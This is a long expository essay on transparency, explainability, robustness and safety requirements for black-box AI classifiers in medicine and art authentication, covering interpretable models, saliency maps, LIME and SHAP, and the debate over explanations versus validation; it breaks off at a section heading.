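# Transparency, Explainability and Robustness Requirements for Black-Box AI in Medicine and the Arts

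## Opaque AI systems and the four requirements placed on them

In artificial intelligence, a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose way of getting from one to the other they cannot follow. Most of the systems that now read medical images, judge who made a painting or generate pictures from a written prompt are black boxes. They are often accurate, but Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) point out in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that not even the designers of such a system can examine the reasoning behind each of its outputs.

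Regulators, doctors and art specialists have responded by demanding that these systems be transparent, explainable, robust and safe. A system can meet one of these demands while failing another, although people often use the four words interchangeably.

### From an image to a score

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. One kind receives a chest X-ray and returns a score for pneumonia. It is a common example of a black box in medicine, and *Ethical Framework for Harnessing the Power of AI in Healthcare and Beyond* (2023) uses it. Another kind receives a photograph of a painting and returns a score for whether Vincent van Gogh painted it. Schaerf, Popovici and Postma (2023) built several of these in *Art Authentication with Vision Transformers* and gave enough detail to follow how one works.

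A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. An X-ray has one brightness value per pixel, and a colour photograph has three. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, the standard size in the Van Gogh study, therefore contains 196,608 numbers.

A deep neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers, through which these numbers pass. In a convolutional network, a common type for images, the first layer takes a small neighbourhood of pixels, multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the products. In the simplest designs it then replaces any negative result with zero. It repeats this at every position in the picture with the same weights, which gives a new grid with high values wherever some small pattern occurs, such as an edge between dark and light. The next layer does the same to the grids that the first one produced. Dozens of layers later, each number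 depends on a large part of the picture. The last layer adds everything up into a single number *z*, and a squashing function turns *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If *z* is 0, the score is 0.5, and if *z* is 3, the score is about 0.95. Someone must also choose a threshold above which the score counts as "pneumonia" or "Van Gogh".

For the painting classifier, Schaerf and colleagues also cut each high-resolution photograph into sixteen patches, add the whole picture, cropped to a square, as a seventeenth image, and average the seventeen scores. Both fine brushwork and overall composition can then affect the result.

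Nobody picks the weights by hand. Training sets them, and training needs examples with known answers. The Van Gogh study used 654 images of accepted works, drawn from the standard catalogue of the painter's output minus those that present-day experts question. Against these it set 669 images of other works. Six hundred were by artists with a related style, such as Cézanne and Toulouse-Lautrec, and 69 were copies, imitations and forgeries. The training program feeds the network a small batch of patches, compares each score *p* with the correct label *y* (1 for Van Gogh, 0 for anyone else) and computes a penalty, the loss:

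$$L = -\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

A genuine Van Gogh with a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, while one with a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The program calculates which direction of change in each of the network's weights would lower the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this with a new batch for thousands of rounds. An X-ray classifier is trained the same way, with diagnoses instead of catalogue entries.

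### Why the full list of parameters is not an explanation

The most accurate network in the Van Gogh study has about 30 million of these weights, or parameters. Anyone with the file can read them all and exactly repeat the calculation for a given painting, but would still not know why the painting scored 0.93.

Reading all the weights in a deep network is a smaller problem than interpreting them. A weight deep inside the network has no meaning on its own, because it multiplies a number that depends on thousands of other weights. No single weight represents "thick paint" or "fluid in the left lung". In *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Samek and Müller (2019) attribute deep networks' reputation as black boxes to this nested, non-linear structure.

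Unlike an opaque model, a readable model (called "interpretable" in the literature) is simple enough in form for a person to follow its whole calculation. For example, a rule might give one point each for fever, cough, crackling breath sounds and low blood oxygen, and flag pneumonia at three points. A doctor could say exactly why it flagged a patient and which change would have reversed the result. The doctor could not follow the same kind of rule if it had a million items, even though each item would be just as simple.

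AI systems can be opaque because of their size and complexity, but Hatherley and colleagues also list deliberate concealment and a lack of technical knowledge. Disclosure helps when a company keeps its model secret, and training or an engineer's help works when a radiologist cannot read a published model. Neither remedy resolves complexity, because even an engineer with full access to the model cannot explain its score. A rule that forces a vendor to publish its model's parameters therefore ends the secrecy but does not make the model explainable.

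Hatherley and colleagues follow the philosopher Anders Søgaard in dividing the remaining opacity into two kinds. *Inference opacity* means that experts cannot say why a model gives a particular output for a given input. *Training opacity* means that they cannot say how the training data produced the model's parameters. Either can occur without the other. A network with only two weights is easy to follow, but if it was trained on shuffled batches and nobody recorded the order, nobody can reconstruct how the weights got their values. Conversely, a table of a million symptom frequencies is far too big to survey, but anyone could recount each entry from the patient records.

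Small changes in a deep network's training data, even in the order of the examples, can lead to a different final model. Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, describe how training runs that differ only in their random starting point can yield models with nearly equal test results but quite different performance in real use.

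Which kind matters depends on who is asking. A patient who wants to know what in the film made the score high is asking about inference. An illustrator whose pictures were used to train an image generator wants to know whether they influenced a particular output, which is a question about training. *Source tracing* is the attempt to answer the illustrator's question by linking a generated work to the training works that influenced it. Researchers call this "data attribution", which can be confused with *painting attribution*, a judgement about who made a painting.

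### What each requirement asks for

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) list seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. An expert group presented the guidelines, which are not themselves law, on 8 April 2019, after a draft had drawn more than 500 comments. The guidelines place explainability under transparency and treat robustness and safety as one requirement. For black boxes, it is better to keep transparency, explainability, robustness and safety separate, because each is assessed with different evidence.

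**Transparency** means being open about a system's data, design, testing and limits, and disclosing that AI is in use. Documents and notices can provide it, and people can write them without understanding the network's calculations.

**Explainability** is the capacity to give a person understandable reasons for a system's output. What counts as understandable depends on the person. In Samek and Müller's medical example, a patient might need to hear only that the blood sugar is too high, a doctor would want the unusual relation between several blood values, and a regulator would care more about patterns across many patients. A readable model's own calculation supplies these reasons. A black box needs a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces afterwards, such as a coloured overlay marking the parts of an X-ray that most affected the score. Language models offer a *chain of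 thought*, the intermediate reasoning text they write before an answer. These explanations can vary in *faithfulness*, the degree to which they match the process that produced the output, and an overlay can look sensible to a radiologist even when its faithfulness is low.

**Robustness** means keeping performance when inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately altered. Petersen and colleagues illustrate it with lung X-rays of the same patients from two manufacturers' scanners, one of them noisier. A robust classifier gives a patient much the same result on either machine. They add that the most robust model possible returns the same answer for every image. Robustness is therefore useful only together with accuracy. A hospital's real goal is *reliability*, a high probability that the system does its job without failure under stated conditions.

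Two common causes of failure are *distribution shift* and *shortcuts*. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on, as when a model trained on records of young, healthy people is used on old, ill patients. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease or the artist. Samek and Müller recount how the winning program in an image-recognition contest identified horses by a copyright watermark that appeared on many of the horse photographs, which the organisers and entrants had overlooked for years. A Van Gogh classifier could fail similarly if the photographs of genuine works came from museums and those of fakes from auction catalogues, because its score might then reflect differences in the photography.

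**Safety**, in the engineering standard that Petersen and colleagues use, is "freedom from unacceptable risk" of injury or damage to health. It depends on the whole system in which the model is used, including equipment and staff. A classifier that fails on one brand of scanner does no harm in a hospital that never uses that brand, but even a very accurate classifier can do harm if staff stop looking at the images themselves. The European Commission therefore asks for a fallback plan for when something goes wrong. A wrong judgement about a painting injures nobody, so for art the definition of safety has to include lost money, damaged reputations and errors in the historical record.

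In the two running examples, meeting the requirements would look roughly like this:

| Requirement | Chest X-ray classifier | Van Gogh classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The hospital can read where the training images came from and how often the system errs for each patient group. Patients know that software read the film. | A buyer can read which works counted as genuine, which as fakes, how the system did on each, and who ran the test. |
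| Explainability | The radiologist learns which signs in this film raised the score, and can check them. | An art historian learns which passages of paint raised the score, and what about them did so. |
| Robustness | Accuracy holds on another hospital's scanner and on noisier films. | Accuracy holds with another camera or other lighting, and against skilled imitations. |
| Safety | Missed cases stay below a limit fixed in advance, and a doctor has a real chance to catch them. | A doubtful score sends the painting to pigment analysis and research into its past owners before anyone sells it. |

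The Van Gogh study shows that a system can do well on one of these requirements and poorly on another. Schaerf and colleagues, two of whom worked at the company Art Recognition, document their sources, settings and results in detail, though licensing keeps the images from being public. This documentation lets readers see that the best network classified 92.5% of all paintings correctly but only 52.7% of imitations, barely better than chance. Imitations had little effect on the overall figure because they were rare, about seven in a typical test set of 138 paintings. The network did poorly on them even though the training procedure gave each one ten times the weight of a work by Cézanne or Toulouse-Lautrec. When the researchers trained again with imitations as the only counterexamples, a different network classified 84.2% of them correctly.

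In medicine, *Reading Race* (2021) reports the reverse case, an ability that was robust but unexplained. It trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other medical images. The networks did so with high accuracy, even when the images were corrupted, cropped or noisy. Clinical experts cannot do this from the same images, and they knew of no visible sign that would make it possible. *Reading Race* warns that a model could use this information to misclassify Black patients, and that a radiologist looking at the same images would have no way to tell.

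### Where the positions part

Hatherley and colleagues report that some experts want to keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions altogether. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distrusts post-hoc explanations, the usual remedy. She argues that an explanation that matched the model completely would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. She prefers models that are readable from the start. Samek and Müller would rather keep the powerful networks and develop methods to explain them. Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations on more modest grounds, as approximations that can still help a doctor anticipate what the system will do and decide when to overrule it.

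Others doubt that doctors need reasons more than anything else. Durán and Jongsma hold that information about a system's reliability can justify relying on it. Ghassemi and colleagues object that explaining how a score arose does not show that the score is right.

Much of this dispute depends on facts that people can check: how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, whether explanations are faithful, whether doctors make better decisions with them, and whether tests catch failures before they affect patients. These facts are harder to check for paintings with no record of who made them, and for systems that outperform the experts meant to supervise them. Even perfect data would not settle whether a patient is owed reasons when those reasons do not make the diagnosis more accurate.

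## The case for requiring an explanation

People who want medical AI to explain its outputs disagree about where the explanations should come from, but they want them for largely the same reasons. Suppose a radiologist sees clear lungs on an X-ray and the classifier returns a pneumonia score of 0.93. If the radiologist knew the score depended on a faint shadow behind the heart, they could look at the shadow again and either change their mind or dismiss it as an old scar. With only the score, they have no medical grounds for deciding whether to accept the classifier's result or keep their own reading.

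Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in the journal version of *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, call this the reconciliation problem. They draw on a list by Maya Krishnan that includes two other problems. The justification problem is that clinicians who cannot follow the reasoning behind an output are not justified in accepting it. The antidiscrimination problem is that these clinicians cannot tell whether bias or a spurious pattern produced the output. Testing can ease some of these worries. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, point out that someone can check whether a model is accurate and fair by comparing a large set of its outputs with existing data, without knowing how the model works.

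Patients also need reasons for other purposes, and test results supply them less well. Doctors normally justify their advice, and patients can question the justification. In *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI*, Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) argue that a bare recommendation cuts this conversation short and leaves the patient without the information that informed consent requires. It can also hide a value judgement. A model might recommend the chemotherapy that prolongs life the most but reduces its quality, and a patient who would have chosen fewer and better months cannot tell that the recommendation favours length over quality.

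A decision is also hard to contest without an explanation. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, which deals with public bodies, treats the ability to explain the rationale for a decision as key to challenging it. This matters most when care is scarce. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, in *"Just" accuracy?* (2022), distinguish fair results from fair procedure. An accurate system for allocating donor livers might do the most good overall, but a patient who does not get a liver can still ask whether the grounds were defensible. Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), are sceptical of most demands for explanation, but they would use a readable model to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines, even if it were somewhat less accurate.

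Lim and colleagues focus more on what doctors gain. They describe a doctor who favours one treatment but sees that a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor investigates, finds a genetic disposition to a disease that they had overlooked, and changes the plan. Deferring to an opaque model would have led to the same treatment, but with the explanation the doctor learned something to use with the next patient and could have rejected the advice if the link had turned out to be spurious. Lim and colleagues call this *critical engagement*, in which the doctor assesses the model's reasons much as they would a colleague's, then keeps or revises their own judgement.

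In Lim and colleagues' second case, a doctor's plan conflicts with the advice of a black box that is more accurate than human practitioners. Keeping to the plan is worse for the patient on average. But a doctor who abandons it acts against their own judgement without knowing what was wrong with it, which Lim and colleagues regard as a loss of integrity. The doctor also learns nothing from the black box, whereas explanations have sometimes taught researchers something new. Lim and colleagues cite a model for predicting outcomes after cardiac arrest that linked those outcomes to creatinine, which doctors measure to assess the kidneys. Researchers then included creatinine in a new score for deciding which of these patients should receive a form of resuscitation that circulates the blood outside the body.

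Lim and colleagues claim only that critical engagement is one reason to prefer a transparent model, and that greater accuracy could outweigh it. They also exclude post-hoc explanations that do not closely match how the black box works. But even a perfectly faithful explanation can be useless. In one case they discuss, a system recommends palliative care over chemotherapy largely because the patient likes badminton, and nobody can tell whether badminton stands in for something medically relevant or is an accident of the training data. They respond that designers should make clear how each factor bears on the recommendation and that doctors need training to question it. This response mostly expresses a hope about future systems and does little to rebut the objection.

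An explanation can only help a doctor catch an AI system's mistakes if it depends on what the system did. Someone might object that doctors only need good arguments, so a language model could write a sound case for each recommendation, regardless of what produced it. Lim and colleagues compare this to a doctor who hires a brilliant rhetorician to defend every decision. The speeches would be just as convincing for the bad decisions.

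### Models that people can read

One way to guarantee this is to use a model whose calculation also serves as the explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends such models for any decision that deeply affects people's lives. Many of the models she favours are short, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

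Her main example comes from criminal justice. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs. On data from one Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences did about as well. Short models also leave less room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one error. Doctors have used hand-made score sheets for decades. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, cite a stroke-prediction model that is as easy to read as those sheets and as accurate as the best machine-learning methods.

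A handful of rules is too crude for some problems. An *additive model* can be more detailed because it gives every feature its own curve and adds up the results:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability, β₀ is a baseline, and each *f* converts one feature's value into points. The left-hand side, the log odds, is the same kind of quantity as the *z* that an X-ray classifier puts through its squashing function. A deep network computes *z* from millions of interacting weights, while an additive model computes it as a sum of curves that a doctor can look at one at a time.

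*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) presents an additive model that predicts which pneumonia patients will die. It was built from the records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died, and uses 46 features for each patient. It also includes ten terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, which a doctor can view as heat maps. The baseline log-odds of death are about −2.2, or a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If all the other terms come to zero, the total is −0.85 and the risk is 30%. Without the fever, the risk would be 14%.

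In the mid-1990s, a large project tested machine learning on pneumonia patients, aiming to admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, but the project also tried a less accurate one that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

The rule was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But the researchers wanted to use the predictions to decide whom to admit. Rating asthmatics as low-risk would have kept them out of hospital and denied them the treatment that had made their risk look low.

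The researchers were sure the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients. They still would not use the networks on patients, because nobody could tell what other patterns needed removing. For example, the networks might also have rated pregnant women as safe to send home because they too had received aggressive treatment. The project instead chose logistic regression, a less accurate model with a single weight for each feature. It also had the asthma problem, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

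When Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model two decades later, they found the asthma pattern again, along with two similar ones that the original project had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. The heart-rate curve looked odd because no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever prepared the data had entered every normal rate as zero. The researchers could see all this in a model that was no less accurate than the opaque methods in their comparison, random forests and boosted trees.

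The asthma curve is easy to repair once someone has seen it. Setting it to zero removes asthma's effect on the model's prediction. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for such edits, calls this conservative, since asthma may well raise the risk. A doctor could also redraw the curve so that asthma raises the predicted risk. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes a third option, which is to add the feature missing from the data and retrain the model.

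All of these repairs depend on knowledge from outside the model. Nothing in the asthma curve marks it as a mistake. Readers need medical training to see that the curve is absurd, and knowledge of how hospitals treat asthmatics to work out where it came from. If nobody qualified looked at it, a readable model would be as dangerous as the neural networks.

Models also become harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. They could not examine every term, so they sorted the terms by how much each contributed for a given patient and read the top of the list. For a patient with a 93% predicted risk, the first item was 40 previous inpatient visits. *No silver bullet* argues that even small, readable models need this kind of help. People who read an explanation directly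 from a decision tree can end up with a long list of conditions, many of which did not affect the result, and finding the ones that did takes a separate computation. Still, Caruana's sorted list shows the actual numbers the model added up, and a black box offers nothing comparable.

Additive models need meaningful features, and a single pixel means little by itself. For images, researchers have designed deep networks that people can partly interpret. A *prototype network* stores small patches from its training images, scores how similar each region of a new X-ray is to the stored patches, and adds up the scores. The radiologist can then see, for example, that the result depends on the similarity between a patch of this lung and a patch from a known case of pneumonia. A *concept-based network* first estimates findings that doctors have names for, such as fluid around the lung or an enlarged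 heart, and then calculates the diagnosis from those findings alone. A doctor who disagrees with a finding can correct it and see how the diagnosis changes. Rueda and colleagues mention capsule networks, in which groups of artificial neurons represent separate properties of an object, as a recent medical example that combines satisfactory accuracy and explainability.

These designs move the opacity to an earlier stage. A deep network still determines how similar two patches are, or whether the heart is enlarged, and nobody can follow how it does so. But a radiologist can check "enlarged heart" against the film, which they cannot do with a bare score for pneumonia.

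Rudin considers a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box when an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this rule with the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely if ever qualify. Rudin's weaker alternative would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Neither rule settles what to do when the black box performs better. *Stop comparing spells* gives a hypothetical example in which a readable model detects 75% of imminent cardiac arrests and an opaque one detects 85%. In his slides for *Transparent ML* (2017), Caruana takes a stricter position than Rudin's rule. He describes a model with excellent test results on data from a million patients and says it is not safe to use unless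 a human expert can understand and edit it first.

### Explaining the black box afterwards

Many hospitals already use systems that fail Caruana's test. Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a substantial proportion of the AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration were black boxes. Post-hoc methods offer some explanation of these systems without replacing them.

Researchers call the coloured overlay on an X-ray a *saliency map*. In its simplest form it reuses the mathematics of training, except that the program leaves the weights alone and calculates how a slight change in each pixel would affect the score:

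$$s_i = \left|\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises *z* by 0.002, the saliency of that pixel is 0.2. The program calculates this for every pixel in one pass back through the network, colours the highest values red and lays the result over the X-ray. The radiologist might see a red area over the lower left lung.

A saliency map shows a radiologist which area of an image the network relied on, but not how the network interpreted that area. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which makes the method look more informative than it is.

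Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It needs no access to the inside of the model, so it works on any classifier. For an X-ray, it goes like this:

1. The program divides the film into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes a large number of copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
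3. It runs every copy through the classifier and records the score.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher the more the copy resembles the original film.
5. It fits a simple formula that predicts the score from which patches are visible, using only a few patches, perhaps ten.
6. It shows the radiologist the patches that count most in this formula.

In step 5 the program looks for the formula *g* that makes the following sum as small as possible, where *f(z)* is the classifier's score for copy *z* and π(*z*) is the weight of that copy:

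$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2$$

The formula describes the classifier only for images close to this film, so another patient's film needs a new formula. For a model that works on patient records, the pieces are symptoms instead of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a flu prediction, with sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against.

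Ribeiro and colleagues' most convincing example is a classifier they trained to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right 94% of the time on messages outside its training set, but LIME, their explanation method, showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem. The researchers note that LIME also has limits. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no selection of patches can explain why, because the sepia covers the whole image.

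Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff fairly among the players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used them to divide a prediction among the features of a case, in a method called SHAP. For example, a model might predict a 10% risk of pneumonia for a patient with neither a cough nor a lung opacity (a pale area on the X-ray), 20% with only the cough, 40% with only the opacity, and 70% with both. The prediction for a patient with both signs is 60 percentage points above the starting value of 10%, and SHAP divides those 60 points between the cough and the opacity.

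The answer depends on which sign comes first, so the method tries both orders and takes the average:

| Order | Points added by the cough | Points added by the opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Cough first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 70 − 20 = 50 |
| Opacity first | 70 − 40 = 30 | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| Average | 20 | 40 |

Alone, the cough would add 10 points and the opacity 30. Together they add 60, and the method splits the extra 20 equally, so the cough gets 20 points and the opacity 40.

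With more features, the credit for feature *i* is an average over every set *S* of the other features. If *F* is the set of all features and *v(S)* is the prediction when only those in *S* are known, then:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, each case gets a weight of one half, as in the table.

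Lundberg and Lee proved that among explanations that add up a credit for each feature, only this one meets three conditions. The credits and the starting value must add up to the model's output, as 10 + 20 + 40 = 70 does. A missing feature must get no credit. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its credit must not fall. LIME in its usual form can break the first condition. If it gave equal weight to all four combinations of cough and opacity, its best-fitting formula would start at 5 and add 20 for the cough and 40 for the opacity, for a total of 65% for a patient whose actual prediction is 70%. Giving more weight to combinations close to the patient narrows this gap but does not close it.

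The credits also depend on the starting point, which in the example is a patient with neither sign. SHAP normally starts from the average prediction, the best guess before anything is known about the patient. Suppose that half of all patients have a cough and half have an opacity, independently of each other. The average prediction is then 35%, and starting from there, SHAP gives the cough 12.5 points and the opacity 22.5 for the same patient and model. Both sets of credits are correct, but they measure the change from different starting points, and a doctor who sees only the credits cannot tell which starting point was used.

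Calculating Shapley values exactly quickly becomes impossible as the number of features grows. The 46 features in the pneumonia data have about 70 trillion combinations, so programs work from a sample and often assume that the features are independent, even though some, such as coughs and lung opacities, are not independent because pneumonia causes both. The calculation is easy for a model that only adds up curves. If the features are independent, each feature's Shapley value on the log-odds scale is the height of its curve above the curve's average, so the model's own curves provide the explanation.

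### How much an approximation can explain

Rudin's central objection, which starts from the same point, is that a perfect explanation would make the black box redundant. Any explanation of a model that people still need must therefore be wrong somewhere. The inventors of the methods accept this, so the dispute is about how much the errors matter. Ribeiro and colleagues write that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the whole model, and Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

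Rudin thinks the cases where an explanation disagrees with the black box matter a great deal, because the user does not know which cases they are. If the two agree 90% of the time, a doctor cannot tell whether today's patient is in the other 10%. An explanation can also match the outputs for the wrong reasons. Rudin describes a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, but not race. Since both are correlated with race in the data, a second model could reproduce the first one's predictions fairly well by predicting that Black people will be arrested. This "explanation" would wrongly imply that the first model uses race. She would rather call such results summaries of predictions, or trends.

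Babic and colleagues also worry that post-hoc explanations give people the false impression that they know how the system works. They call these explanations "fool's gold" and the understanding they give "ersatz". Changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and even experts may be unable to say why. After an accident, investigators would have to piece together what happened from explanations that only approximate the system's calculation. Babic and colleagues would therefore not make explanations a condition for approving medical devices, though they accept that researchers can use them to generate hypotheses and improve a system.

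Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be false in detail and still be useful. Scientists learn from idealised models they know to be literally false, and patients rely on doctors whose stated reasons often do not match how they reached their judgement. In their view, clinicians need *functional understanding*, a good enough grasp of how the system behaves to anticipate its outputs. They cite experiments in which explanations helped people predict a model's outputs and helped radiologists decide when to overrule a model, but also others in which explanations made people and models perform worse together.

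In the example of the cough and the opacity, both sides can have a point. The Shapley credits add up exactly for the patient who has both signs. But a doctor who used them to predict the model's output without the cough would subtract 20 points and expect 50%, when the actual output is 40%. The doctor would still be right that the opacity counts for more than the cough, and that removing either one lowers the predicted risk. That is good enough for deciding where to look first. But in a hospital that admits patients at 45%, the doctor would wrongly expect the model to recommend admission without the cough.

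The comparison with human experts is weaker than Hatherley and colleagues suggest. They ask why critics hold post-hoc explanations to a higher standard than the often biased explanations of doctors. One reason is that a colleague can answer a follow-up question and take responsibility for the answer, while a post-hoc overlay can do neither. Hatherley and colleagues partly make up for this by combining post-hoc explanations with what Theunissen and Browning call institutional explanations, which cover who designed the system, what they did to avoid bias and how they involved clinicians. This gives a doctor better grounds for relying on the system in general, but it does not help with a score that looks wrong for a particular patient.

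Whether an explanation is good enough also depends on what the doctor wants to do with it. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, suggest that a list of feature contributions may be sufficient for telling a patient about a risk, but that justifying a treatment requires a causal mechanism or an account of what would happen otherwise. The 40 points for the opacity do not mean that clearing it up would lower the patient's risk by 40 points. A readable model has the same limitation. The asthma rule was a terrible guide to treatment even though it described the model with complete accuracy.

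The usefulness of an explanation also depends on the kind of data. Cinà and colleagues point out that when an explanation of a prediction from health records highlights a patient's glucose level, a doctor can judge whether that makes sense. When an overlay marks the kidney on a scan, nobody knows whether the network responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. Location alone can expose a crude shortcut. Rudin mentions an X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on some of the films, and she grants that a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this. A shortcut based on something inside the lung would be much harder to spot.

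Post-hoc explanation is harder to defend because it works best on records with meaningful features, where Rudin finds that readable models usually do as well as black boxes. Deep networks have their clearest advantage on images, where an explanation is often just a red patch that the radiologist still has to interpret.

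## The case for judging a system by its tested performance

When the only explanation for a classifier's score is a red patch on the X-ray, a radiologist might learn more from the classifier's past performance. If it missed fewer cases of pneumonia than radiologists do, across thousands of X-rays from hospitals like the radiologist's own, that is a reason to take its score seriously, even if nobody can explain how the network produced it.

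*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that hospitals should rely on rigorous validation, which means testing a system on cases with known answers. Supporters of explainable AI hope that explanations will earn the trust of staff and show how a system reaches its decisions, but the paper considers validation a more direct route to those goals. It is most critical of explanations for single patients. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* follows it in concluding that current methods cannot give a doctor the reasons behind one patient's prediction. According to *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models*, such explanations can also lead doctors to trust a poor model because its explanation confirms what they already believed, or to dismiss a good one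 because its explanation conflicts with clinical knowledge.

A single accuracy figure is not enough to judge a system. Advocates of validation want tests on many different populations, with evidence that patients do better and that no group does worse. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* treats predictive performance, faithfulness and patient benefit as separate properties that each need their own testing.

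But even thorough validation produces averages. A classifier that is right on 95% of 10,000 films makes 500 mistakes, and 80 of them could fall among the 200 films from a portable machine, an error rate of 40% for those patients. Testers will find this if they think to check the portable films separately. An explanation can prompt them to do this, as it could have with the network that had picked up on the printed word "portable". Someone can therefore use explanations to decide what to test and still distrust them when treating patients.

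### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have always relied on treatments they could not explain. Prince and Savulescu (2025) take up the argument in *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because engineers understand the forces on it almost completely, but nobody understands the body that well. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of using lithium to stabilise mood, they are still unsure why it helps. Prince and Savulescu give paracetamol, which anyone can buy without a prescription, as another example.

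Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed they were wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. Researchers stopped one trial of beta-carotene early because, among participants at high risk of lung cancer, those who took it were developing more cancer and dying more often than those who did not.

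London concludes that where theory is this unreliable, a careful test is better evidence than a good explanation, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable models against this charge. The charge also assumes that the simpler model is less accurate, which Rudin disputes for many tasks.

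London still wants tight limits on use. He argues that regulators should approve a model for particular decisions, as they approve a drug for particular conditions, after tests on several data sets and a trial against standard care. London applies this argument to the pneumonia models that rated asthmatics as low-risk. Their predictions were correct for patients who receive standard care, so a hospital could have used them to find patients who were likely to die despite that care and might need more. They were wrong only as a guide to whom to send home, which the data could not show. London thinks the researchers needed to define the decision and test the model for it, but did not need a readable model.

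However, the obvious test, checking the neural networks against other records from the same hospitals, would have misled the researchers. The networks would have passed because the asthmatics in those records had also gone to intensive care. Testing the real decision would have meant sending some asthmatics home to see how they fared, whereas the readable rule exposed the problem without putting anyone at risk.

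The comparison with drugs has another weak point. A lithium tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, although patients respond to it differently, whereas a classifier receives a new input every time. Its output can change with the scanner or the way local staff record data. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021), which takes London's side, mentions that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. A successful trial of a model therefore supports narrower conclusions than a successful drug trial, and a hospital has to test the model again on its own patients.

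Prince and Savulescu also report the view that doctors accept unexplained treatments because they can at least form scientifically plausible hypotheses about how they work. Even that is difficult with some black boxes. For example, nobody has a good hypothesis about how neural networks recognise a patient's race from an X-ray.

### Computational reliabilism

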